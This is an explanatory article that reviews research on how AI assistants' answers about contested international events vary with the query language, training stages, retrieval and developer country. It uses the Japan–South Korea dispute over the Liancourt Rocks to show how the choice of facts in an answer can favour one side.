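# How AI models should choose which national perspectives to present on contested international events

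## What does it mean for an assistant to choose national perspectives?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about wars, borders and history, many of which governments disagree about. An international event or question is contested when governments or peoples give conflicting accounts of the facts, the causes or the legal position. For example, Russia and Ukraine disagree about why their war began, and Japan and South Korea disagree about who owns the Liancourt Rocks, which lie in the sea between them. A national perspective is the account of such an event that a state's government, media or public typically gives.

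An assistant that answers a question about one of these events includes some accounts, leaves out others, and gives some more room than the rest. "Choose" is a loose word for this, since nobody at the company picks the facts for each answer. The selection comes out of the text the model learned from, the training its developer gave it afterwards, and whatever a web search happened to return. Researchers often discuss the problem under the name of geopolitical bias, which *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) treats as a preference for specific national perspectives on controversial historical events. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind the assistants.)

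The audience for such answers is small but growing. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reported no rise in Britain or the United States. Many of the new users therefore live far from the companies that make the models.

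Many people who use chatbots for news give them something close to an editor's job. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of these users ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines. These figures are self-reported, and most of the gap reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Still, a reader who doesn't click through sees only what the answer contains. Chupilkin (2026) warns in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* that readers may take such an answer for an independent assessment without knowing whose perspectives went into it.

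### Where a national slant enters an answer

The first opportunity is pretraining, when a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Countries and languages contribute very unequal shares of that text, and some governments control much of the news in their language. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Nature*, showed that state-controlled media can shape a model's output through the training data. In the study's audits of commercial models, queries in Chinese produced more positive responses about China's institutions and leaders than the same queries in English, a difference the developers need not have intended.

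A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it to answer the way they want, typically using example answers and ratings of its attempts. The people who decide what counts as a good answer have their own sense of what is reasonable to say about Taiwan or Crimea. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by comparing seven small models before and after post-training. They described an incident between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and measured the probability the model gave to each. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was statistically indistinguishable from neutral on China. Afterwards it favoured China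 at odds of roughly 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, the shift went in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region.

Bladon and Bent's title is stronger than their evidence. They accept that pretrained models may hold leanings that don't show up when the models are forced to choose between two letters. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which does not single out national bias, tracked one small model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training stages. The measured proportion of bias was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after the first round of post-training and 51.5% at the end. On that evidence, both pretraining and post-training contribute. It seems plausible that pretraining creates the associations and post-training affects which of them appear in the model's answers, but neither experiment settles this for the much larger models that people use.

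To answer questions about events after its training data ends, an assistant also has to search the web and fetch pages when the user asks, which is called retrieval. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared search engines and language models on news events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in their own language, domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the four language models, all from 2024 or 2025. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that six chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. It also found that different chatbots drew on materially different pools of sources for the same events, so a user's choice of chatbot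 affects which sources the answer draws on.

The last step is writing, when the assistant may have to reduce several web pages and a great deal of background knowledge to a few paragraphs. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis that reviews the wider research, describes summarising as selecting and aggregating perspectives, with omission as a form of bias. A model can also hide a disagreement by merging conflicting accounts. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), an analysis of divergent historical narratives, gives the example of one source that reports 15,000 casualties and another that reports 1,500. A model that averages them gets 8,250, a figure neither source gave. Reporting both figures and their sources preserves the disagreement, which is also a fact about the event.

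These stages overlap. For instance, the language of a question affects both the associations a model draws on and the pages a search finds, which helps explain why an assistant can answer the same question differently in different languages.

### Stance, framing and curation

Stance is the position an answer takes, and researchers usually measure it as agreement with one side's statements. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave ten prompts to five American, French and Chinese models and told them to take a firm position. One statement was that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law. Mistral, the French model, agreed, while Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, called the intervention "a hegemonic war action". Such differences are easy to score. But ChatGPT presented arguments on both sides despite the instruction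 to be firm, and a measure of stance captures little about which arguments it chose.

Framing is the choice of words, causes and starting point used to present a set of facts. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls the same military conduct a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when another does.

Curation is the choice of which facts, claims, parties and sources an answer includes, in what order and at what length. Curation bias is a systematic skew in that choice towards one side, and it can exist even when the stance is neutral. One lopsided paragraph may be an accident, but the same lean across many questions is a bias. Much of the literature follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in 1993 defined framing as selection and salience, which is broad enough to include curation. The narrower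 terms are useful because an editor can fix a loaded word by replacing it, but has to find a missing fact before adding it.

The rocks between Japan and South Korea show the difference. Koreans call them Dokdo, the Japanese call them Takeshima, and a third name, the Liancourt Rocks, comes from European charts. They consist of two main islets and several dozen smaller ones, about 0.2 square kilometres in all. Suppose a user asks who owns them, and the assistant has room for one paragraph. It might write this:

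> Japan and South Korea both claim the islets, and South Korea controls them. Japan's cabinet placed them under Shimane Prefecture in January 1905, and the prefecture then licensed sea lion hunting there. In 1951, while the Allies were drafting the San Francisco Peace Treaty, South Korea asked the United States to add the islets to the territories Japan would renounce. The United States declined, and the treaty does not name them. South Korea has stationed security personnel there since 1954. Japan has proposed taking the question to the International Court of Justice three times, and South Korea has refused each time.

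Or it might write this:

> Japan and South Korea both claim the islets, and South Korea controls them. A Korean government record of 1454 lists two islands in the area, one of which South Korea identifies as the islets. In 1877 Japan's highest government council told the home ministry that Japan had nothing to do with two islands there, and South Korea also identifies one of these as the islets. A Korean imperial ordinance of 1900 placed "Seokdo" under a Korean county, and South Korea takes Seokdo to be the islets. Japan incorporated the islets in 1905, during its war with Russia. It took over Korea's foreign relations later that year and annexed Korea in 1910.

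Both paragraphs are accurate and calm, and they open with the same sentence. Neither names an owner, so a test of stance would score both as neutral. But someone who reads only the first will probably think that Japan has a legal title and that Korea refuses to let a court examine it. Someone who reads only the second will probably think that Japan took the islets as a step towards taking all of Korea, and that Korea has since got them back.

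The first paragraph follows the case in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *10 points to understand the Takeshima Dispute*, and the second follows the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea's *Dokdo, Korean Territory* (2014). The two ministries also frame the same Japanese decision of 1905 in opposite terms. Japan's ministry says that Japan "reaffirmed" a sovereignty it already had, while South Korea's says that Japan made an illegal "attempt" at incorporation. Using either wording in the paragraphs above would change their framing but not their curation.

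The ministries also select which evidence to present. A timeline from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea goes from two Allied occupation orders of 1946 to the peace treaty. It leaves out the August 1951 letter in which Dean Rusk, a senior American diplomat, told South Korea that according to American information the islets were "never treated as part of Korea". None of the ten points in the Japanese ministry's brochure is about the 1877 order.

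Each side also has a reply to the other's best facts, and whether to include the reply is one more decision:

- On the 1900 ordinance, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan asks why, if Korea meant Dokdo, the text used a different name. The Korean original, reproduced in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea's *Q&A on Dokdo*, does indeed read "Seokdo"; the ministry added "Dokdo" in brackets.
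- On the treaty, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea answers that the text names three islands as examples out of roughly 3,000, so silence about one of the others proves nothing.
- On 1905, Japan stresses that no other nation protested. A historian interviewed in The Korea Times' *Japan’s failed lobby for Dokdo in Peace Treaty (1)* (2012) points out that Japan informed Korea only in March 1906, after dismantling the Korean foreign ministry that could have objected.

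### Why a short answer cannot leave the choice out

The Japanese brochure sets out ten points and six further questions, and the Korean one adds fifteen questions to its main text. A paragraph has room for perhaps six facts. If twenty facts are relevant, there are 38,760 ways to select six of them, ignoring their order. Many of these selections would be poor by any standard, but none is a natural default, so an assistant has to choose.

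Even an assistant that says only that Japan and South Korea both claim the islets is choosing a perspective. The Korean ministry's official position is that "no territorial dispute exists regarding Dokdo", while the Japanese brochure has the word "dispute" in its title. Calling the islets disputed is therefore closer to Tokyo's description than to Seoul's. An assistant should probably still call them disputed, since the two governments plainly disagree.

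Giving three facts for each side would clearly improve on either paragraph above, but something would still have to determine which three, which country comes first, and whether the American role in 1951 counts for Japan or stands on its own. A longer answer can leave out less and still emphasize facts unevenly. For example, it could mention the 1877 order in half a sentence and give the peace treaty a paragraph. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measures how an answer distributes emphasis among the arguments it raises, separately from the position it takes.

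Users can ask for more, and many do, but their follow-up questions start from what the first answer contained. A reader of the first paragraph knows to ask about the treaty but has no reason to ask about 1877. According to *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), readers often fail to notice viewpoints conveyed through textual choices. Omissions are unusually easy to spot in the case of the islets, because two governments have published their lists of facts and anyone can compare them. For many events no such lists exist, and an auditor has to draw one up before checking what an answer left out.

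### Why a country is not one voice

"The Japanese perspective" is shorthand that can hide differences among Japanese sources, as the dispute over the islets shows. South Korea's case rests partly on Japanese documents, including the 1877 order, and Japanese officials disagreed among themselves around 1905. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Republic of Korea's *Q&A on Dokdo* quotes a foreign ministry official in Tokyo who wanted a watchtower on the islets to monitor enemy ships, and a home ministry official who thought that seizing rocks "considered as belonging to Korea" was not worth the suspicion it would arouse. Seoul selected those quotations because they help its case, but they are still Japanese views, and an answer that gave only the current Japanese foreign ministry's position would leave them out.

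A Russian view of the war in Ukraine could be the Kremlin's, or that of Russians who left the country because they oppose the war. An assistant that reports only the Kremlin's view leaves out the exiles, and one that presents the exiles' view as "the Russian view" misleads readers about the Russian state's position. The practical remedy is to name who holds each view. "Japan's foreign ministry holds" is a narrower claim than "Japan believes", and readers can check it.

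Some peoples live across several countries. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which examines how models represent such communities, observes that two answers about one of them can contain the same facts but differ in framing, with one organized around the community's continuity across the border and the other around a single country's administrative boundaries. The Kurds live in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and have no state of their own, so an answer about northern Syria could quote the Turkish, Syrian, American and Russian governments at equal length without including a Kurdish source.

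## How much does an answer change with the language of the question?

A Turkish speaker and a Kurdish speaker can ask the same assistant about the same airstrike and receive different death tolls. Researchers measure such differences by asking the same model the same question and changing only the query language.

Chupilkin ran the widest such test in September 2026, using ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. Each pair has a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement on the same topic. For example, one pair consists of the claims that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and that Ukraine was justified in seeking membership to protect itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored their agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

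For each language, Chupilkin then calculated a balance:

> balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 to 100, and a negative number means more agreement with Ukraine's side. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements 15 on average and the pro-Ukrainian ones 80 would have a balance of −65.

Averaged over the three models, the balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic. It was negative in all 112 languages, so the query language changed how strongly the models leaned towards Ukraine but not which side they favoured overall.

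Russian is close to average on this measure. Chupilkin also gave each country a score by averaging over its official languages, and the mean country score was −47.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Russian is 3 points from that mean and Ukrainian is more than 22. So most of the gap between the two languages exists because the models are unusually favourable to Ukraine in Ukrainian. On average, these three models do not repeat the Kremlin's case in Russian.

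The country scores also resemble the world's political divisions over the war. After Ukraine, the most pro-Ukrainian scores belong to Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. Across 35 countries that the Pew Research Center polled in 2024, scores leaned more towards Russia where more people viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also leaned more towards Russia where governments gave less support to six United Nations resolutions on the war (0.38 across 183 countries) and where governments gave Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donor countries). The scores share about a third of their variation with public opinion, 15% with the votes and half with aid. Chupilkin suspects that wartime messaging reached the models through their training text, but did not trace it there.

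### Which names and words an answer uses

An agreement score measures stance, but a user who asks about a war gets paragraphs, and the language of the question may also affect what they mention. Testing this requires free-form answers and a list of things they could have mentioned. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had both in *Same question, different history*. They asked eleven models, in twelve languages, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. Russia, for example, credits Alexander Popov with the radio, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. The researchers collected 75,896 answers and had model judges (language models that score other models' answers) record which claimants each answer named.

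| Claimant | Dispute | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci | telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Newton | calculus | English | 100% | 100% |

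Guey and colleagues found that asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds of naming that person by 80% (95% confidence interval 33% to 143%), after adjusting for answer length, the form of the question and each claimant's prominence. If half of the answers would otherwise name a claimant, an 80% rise in the odds would increase that share to about 64%.

Changing the language of the question increases mentions of people whom the models might otherwise leave out. The Wright brothers and Newton appear in nearly every answer in any language, so people who ask in English read about their own heroes and are the least likely to read about anyone else's. A Brazilian who asks in Portuguese will usually read about both the Wrights and Santos-Dumont.

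Most of these answers would pass a test of whether the model takes sides, since only 4.6% presented a single inventor as settled fact, and only 0.8% of those about the radio did. But about half of the answers about the radio in languages other than Russian did not mention Popov. This was partly because some of those questions gave the model two other names to choose between, but the language of the question made a bigger difference when the question named nobody.

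Two smaller checks support the result. Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the rest, so length does not explain why they named more people. Magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, served as a control and showed little or no effect. However, inventions are a mild subject, and nine of the twelve languages are European. The pattern may be weaker or stronger for a massacre or a border dispute.

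Language can affect framing even when the facts stay the same. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) twice gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups had published in May 2019, just after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The statement listed "red lines" for him, including territorial concessions. Smirnov asked the model to translate the text and then for a political analysis, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. Both analyses gave the correct date, described the same kinds of signatories and reported Zelensky's 73% of the vote. But the Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" who practised "normative restraint" of those in power.

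Smirnov cautions against treating the Ukrainian version as neutral and the Russian version as a distortion, because the vocabulary of watchdogs and restraint comes from Western liberal political science and carries its own view of what elected leaders owe to activists. Smirnov held only one conversation in each language, and a model's wording varies between conversations, so some of the contrast may be due to chance. PulseAugur's *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, a machine-written summary of a later version of the study, reports that Claude Opus showed the same pattern, though its strength differed between models.

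Chupilkin's three models are all American, and a model from elsewhere may behave differently when the language changes. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a Policy Genome audit that put seven questions about Russian wartime claims to six chatbots, including whether Ukraine had staged the massacre at Bucha. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin terms, such as "coup" for Ukraine's Maidan revolution and "special military operation" for the invasion.

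The audit asked seven questions, so 29% is two answers. A change from none to two could easily be luck, and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, describes the English and Ukrainian answers more cautiously, saying most were fully or partly accurate. The audit is good evidence that DeepSeek sometimes adopts the Kremlin's words in Russian, but seven questions are too few to estimate how often.

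Training a model for the community that will use it may not fix this. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four freely downloadable models that share a base, Google's Gemma 3, on ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Lapa, the version for Ukrainian users, resisted Russian disinformation least when the question came in Russian, while Saiga, the version for Russian users, rejected it most firmly. Lapa's training in Ukrainian apparently did not carry over to Russian, which is a problem because many people in Ukraine use both languages.

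### Earlier studies of borders and death tolls

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. It introduced BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories with 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. A typical question is whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa, is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. The researchers asked each question in the claimants' languages and, as a control, in English.

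GPT-4, then among the strongest models, named the country in control of a disputed territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. On Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. But on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic.

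Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 always to pick one country. It still added a note in Russian that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, and a note in Ukrainian that the annexation was illegal. Without the instruction, its answers might have consisted mostly of such notes. The study measured which country the model picked when it had to choose, and ordinary users rarely require it to choose.

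For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a research database. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each airstrike had killed, repeating every question 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of error of 11 and 12 points. When they counted evasive answers as zero deaths, the gap grew to more than 50%.

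Those evasive answers were far more common in the attacker's language, where GPT-3.5 often denied that the strike had happened or described something else. In Turkish, it repeatedly answered questions about Kurdish deaths in Turkish airstrikes by describing how Kurdish militants had killed 13 Turkish citizens in a cave.

When the researchers asked more broadly what had happened in each strike, the language also affected which details the answers included. The Arabic answers mentioned the killing of children six times as often as the Hebrew answers. They also mentioned the United Nations 13 times, while the Hebrew answers never did. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

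The gap between languages came partly from what the media on one side left out and partly from the model's own errors. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked Arabic news reports from the days after each strike to see whether the model had absorbed propaganda, and the reports did not fit that explanation. Their death tolls matched those in the database, which draws largely on international media, while GPT-3.5's Arabic figures were much higher than both. The model had probably attached numbers from larger, better-known attacks to smaller ones. In Turkish, the researchers found a news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

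A small rerun on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, gave results in the same direction. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many now search the web, so we can't assume that current assistants are still off by a third. BorderLines and the airstrike study compared the languages of the parties to a dispute. In later work, Chupilkin added dozens of languages whose speakers have no direct part in the war and found differences among them too, and Guey and colleagues let models answer freely instead of forcing a choice. GPT-4 switched its answer on Crimea depending on the language, whereas in Chupilkin's averages even the Russian answers favor Ukraine. Because the two tests use different questions, we can't tell from them how much the models themselves changed.

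### Is the language really the cause?

All of these studies assume that a question keeps its meaning when translated. That assumption is safest for short factual questions such as "Who invented the radio?", which are hard to mistranslate. It is less safe for Chupilkin's statements, one of which gives NATO's expansion "substantial responsibility" for the war. If a translation turned "substantial" into "primary", the model's agreement with the statement would fall even if its view of NATO were the same in both languages. Software both produced and checked Chupilkin's translations, and no independent check established that they mean the same thing.

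Li and colleagues reduced this risk by translating one template into each language and inserting the names of territories and countries separately, because translation software may have a geopolitical slant. This produced some bad grammar in languages that change the endings of names. Even with careful translation, the effect of a language is hard to separate from the effect of the particular questionnaire, a limitation that *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges in its own tests of political questionnaires in three languages.

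Weak performance in small languages is a more serious problem for Chupilkin's ranking. If a model barely understood Sango and gave every statement a noncommittal 50, its balance would be zero. Answers in every language lean towards Ukraine, so vaguer answers move the balance towards zero, which looks like a move towards Russia on Chupilkin's map. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, and Mali, the Maldives and Laos are also near that end. All of them have official languages with relatively little text online. Chupilkin notes that some countries at this end of the list, including the Central African Republic and Mali, have military ties with Russia, but poor comprehension of their languages could also explain their scores.

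Models' weaker command of smaller languages could not easily explain the rest of the pattern. Russian has far more text online than Ukrainian, and the models lean less towards Ukraine in Russian. The models handle both Swedish and Mandarin well, and the two differ by 11 points. The correlation with aid, the strongest of the three, comes from 41 donors, most of them rich countries with well-documented languages. The airstrike study is a cleaner test, because the attacker's language has fewer speakers in one conflict (Hebrew, with about a fortieth as many as Arabic) and more in the other (Turkish, with several times as many as Kurmanji, the main Kurdish language). The estimates were lower in the attacker's language both times. Some language effects are therefore real, but the exact position of a language such as Sango is not very reliable.

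Because some countries share languages, the 197 country scores contain much less information than 197 independent measurements would. The single score for Arabic, for example, enters the calculation for every Arabic-speaking country. Chupilkin tested whether this overlap created the pattern by merging countries with identical sets of languages. The correlations became slightly stronger (0.64 with public opinion, 0.45 with the votes and −0.72 with aid), so shared languages did not create it.

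Even after merging, neighbouring countries are not independent of each other. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have three languages but much the same history with Moscow. The published margins of error also treat the list of countries as fixed. Chupilkin gives a range of 0.44 to 0.62 for the public opinion correlation, but a standard calculation that treats the 35 countries as a sample gives roughly 0.29 to 0.76. The correlation is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

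A model may score a statement one way and answer an open question on the same subject another way. Kamińska and Klynina, reviewing earlier research, report that models give substantively different answers when they are free to ignore the fixed options, and that small changes in wording can shift the results. The free answers about inventions show that language also has an effect outside multiple-choice tests. On wars, however, the recent free-answer evidence is limited to one document from Smirnov and seven questions from Samokhodskyi. No study described here asks open questions about a war in as many languages as Chupilkin used and records which facts each answer included.

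It is also unclear when the language has its effect. Russian might influence which facts a model recalls when it reads the question, or which words it is likely to use once it starts to write. The inventions study can't separate the two, because the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. Guey and colleagues propose varying the language of the question while fixing the language of the answer. If Popov still appeared more often in English answers to Russian questions, the language of the question would be responsible. Adjusting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the query language barely reduced the effect, so differences in how much Wikipedia says about each person explain little of it.

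Some of these differences may be reasonable. Smirnov raises the possibility that the model is adapting to what its readers know and expect, and Guey and colleagues accept that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian user well. But this defence covers only additions and emphasis, and cannot justify giving a lower death toll for the same airstrike in Hebrew than in Arabic, or naming a different country as the owner of Crimea. A user who asks in one language also has no sign that the same question in another language would have brought up another name.

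## How much depends on the country where the model was built?

Chupilkin's three models all came from American companies, so that test could not show whether a Chinese or French model would lean the same way on Ukraine. To separate the effect of the model's country from the effect of the language, researchers ask models from several countries the same questions in several languages. With one American model, one Chinese model and two languages, they can compare four sets of answers. If the models agree within each language but both change when the language changes, the language explains the difference. If each model gives the same answer in both languages but the models disagree with each other, the difference comes from the models. In practice both usually matter, and the language often affects one model more than another.

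The effect of the developer's country is harder to isolate than that of the question's language. Researchers can translate a question and hold everything else fixed, but they can't rebuild the same model in another country. Models from different countries also differ in size, training text and company policy, so a gap between an American and a Chinese model may be due more to the companies than to their countries.

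### Language against developer country

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) applied this design to the United States and China. They drew 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news and 30 about China from American news, including American policy on Taiwan and China's control over Tibet. They put each issue into requests for everyday writing, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report, producing 36,000 prompts per model across English and Chinese. A model judge then labelled each response as favourable to the issue, neutral or critical.

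The table below shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones. A negative number means critical texts outnumbered favourable ones.

| Model | Developer country | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
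| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen-3 | China | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On issues about China, every model produced more neutral texts than any other kind, but in English all four, including the two Chinese models, produced more critical texts than favourable ones. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable to China in Chinese than DeepSeek was in English. The developer's country mattered more on issues about the United States, where in both languages the American models were favourable on balance and the Chinese models were critical. The gap between the two countries' models was also wider in Chinese than in English, at 24 points compared with 9 on China issues and 28 compared with 13 on US issues.

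Lim and Röttger also compared the full distributions of labels, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between developer countries, so the effect of language was only about a fifth larger. They call their findings on developer country descriptive because they could not separate the country's effect from differences in training.

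A text that favours a "US issue" does not always favour the United States, since the list of such issues includes China's own report on American human rights. Translation may also affect the scores. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the issues with the largest language gaps for three of the four models. The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, while the Chinese version reads more like a neutral description of China's influence abroad.

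In a broader test, language outweighed the model's country of origin by a much larger margin. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages. Its 14 topics were social and political questions, such as immigration, democracy and public transport, rather than international disputes. Each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones on every topic in every language. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell on a scale between that model's passages in favour and those against.

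Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in that position, topic 26% and the model 12%, which is the basis for the paper's headline result that language matters five times as much as the choice of model. But systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages written by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Language therefore explains about 7% of all the variation, and the model between 1% and 2%. Replacing one word of the request with a near-synonym moved the neutral position about twice as far as changing the model did (0.163 against 0.085), though less far than changing the language (0.284).

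The topics partly explain why language came out five times as important here and only a fifth more important for Lim and Röttger, since no government has a position to defend on public transport in general. The method probably matters as well. Amayuelas and colleagues measured each model against its own arguments. A model whose harshest case against a government is mild could therefore receive the same score as one with a much harsher case, if the neutral passages of each fall halfway between its own two sides. The method can thus hide one of the differences that people would most expect between models from different countries. It also compares individual models, so the 12% is not an estimate for developer country.

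### Where the developer country makes a difference

Disputes in which the developer's own country is a party are a more direct test. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, chose four:

- **The Liancourt Rocks**, claimed by South Korea and Japan.
- **The "comfort women"**, whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Many were Korean.
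- **Goguryeo**, an ancient kingdom whose heritage both Korea and China claim.
- **The Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands**, which Japan controls and China claims.

They asked five models about each dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. In each language, they asked an open question, asked the model to answer as a historian, gave it a true-or-false statement and had it choose between two countries. This produced 16 answers per model on each dispute. Human raters decided which side each answer took, and the table counts the answers for each side. Nearly all the other answers were neutral, evasive or irrelevant.

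| Model | Developer country | Liancourt Rocks (Korea–Japan) | Comfort women (Korea–Japan) | Goguryeo (Korea–China) | Senkaku/Diaoyu (China–Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom | South Korea | 12–1 | 9–3 | 10–2 | 8–5 |
| Qwen1.5 | China | 9–2 | 8–5 | 5–7 | 7–6 |
| Rakuten | Japan | 9–0 | 4–3 | 5–1 | 5–5 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 10–4 | 8–4 | 6–6 | 6–7 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 6–0 | 7–0 | 11–1 | 2–4 |

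The Korean model favoured Korea in all three disputes that involve Korea, and only the Chinese model favoured China on Goguryeo, by a small margin. The Japanese model never favoured Japan on the Liancourt Rocks, even when prompted in Japanese. Kim and Kim describe its answers as split between Japan and Korea, but their list of those answers contains none for Japan.

All five models leaned towards Korea on the rocks, so something other than the developer country must have affected their answers. South Korea's control of the rocks may have helped, although Japan controls the Senkakus and did not get a similar majority. Answers on the Senkakus differed by language. In English, the five models' answers favoured Japan 11 times and China once. In Chinese, they favoured China ten times and Japan five times.

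A model's nationality can also be unclear. Rakuten's developers started from Mistral 7B, a French model, and Bllossom's started from Llama 3. That makes Bllossom and Llama 3 a useful comparison. Llama 3's answers on Goguryeo split 6–6, while Bllossom's, after further training for Korean users, split 10–2 in Korea's favour. With 16 answers per dispute, small differences could easily be chance, and all the models except GPT-4 were small even when they were new.

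Whether a model favours its home country also depends on the comparison. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six leaders, six countries and regions, and the United Nations on a scale from 1 to 5. They distinguish two kinds of bias:

- **Absolute bias** compares a model's rating of one leader with its ratings of the others.
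- **Relative bias** compares its rating of a leader with other models' ratings of the same leader.

DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, which suggests a relative bias towards China. It did not favour China in absolute terms, since it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi and gave its highest ratings for any place to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, which was built in France, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

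The prompt language also changed these ratings. DeepSeek rated both Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) similarly found that models generally favoured democratic leaders but rated authoritarian ones more favourably when prompted in Mandarin. Language and developer country can also interact. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, Mistral favoured France only when asked in French.

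Two later tests found little sign that models favor the country where they were built. In one part of *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), China's Qwen-3, like three Western models, nearly always ranked the United States above an unbiased baseline and China below it. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries. American and Chinese models leaned the same way, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer country. The bias went against the United States when that country stood to lose power.

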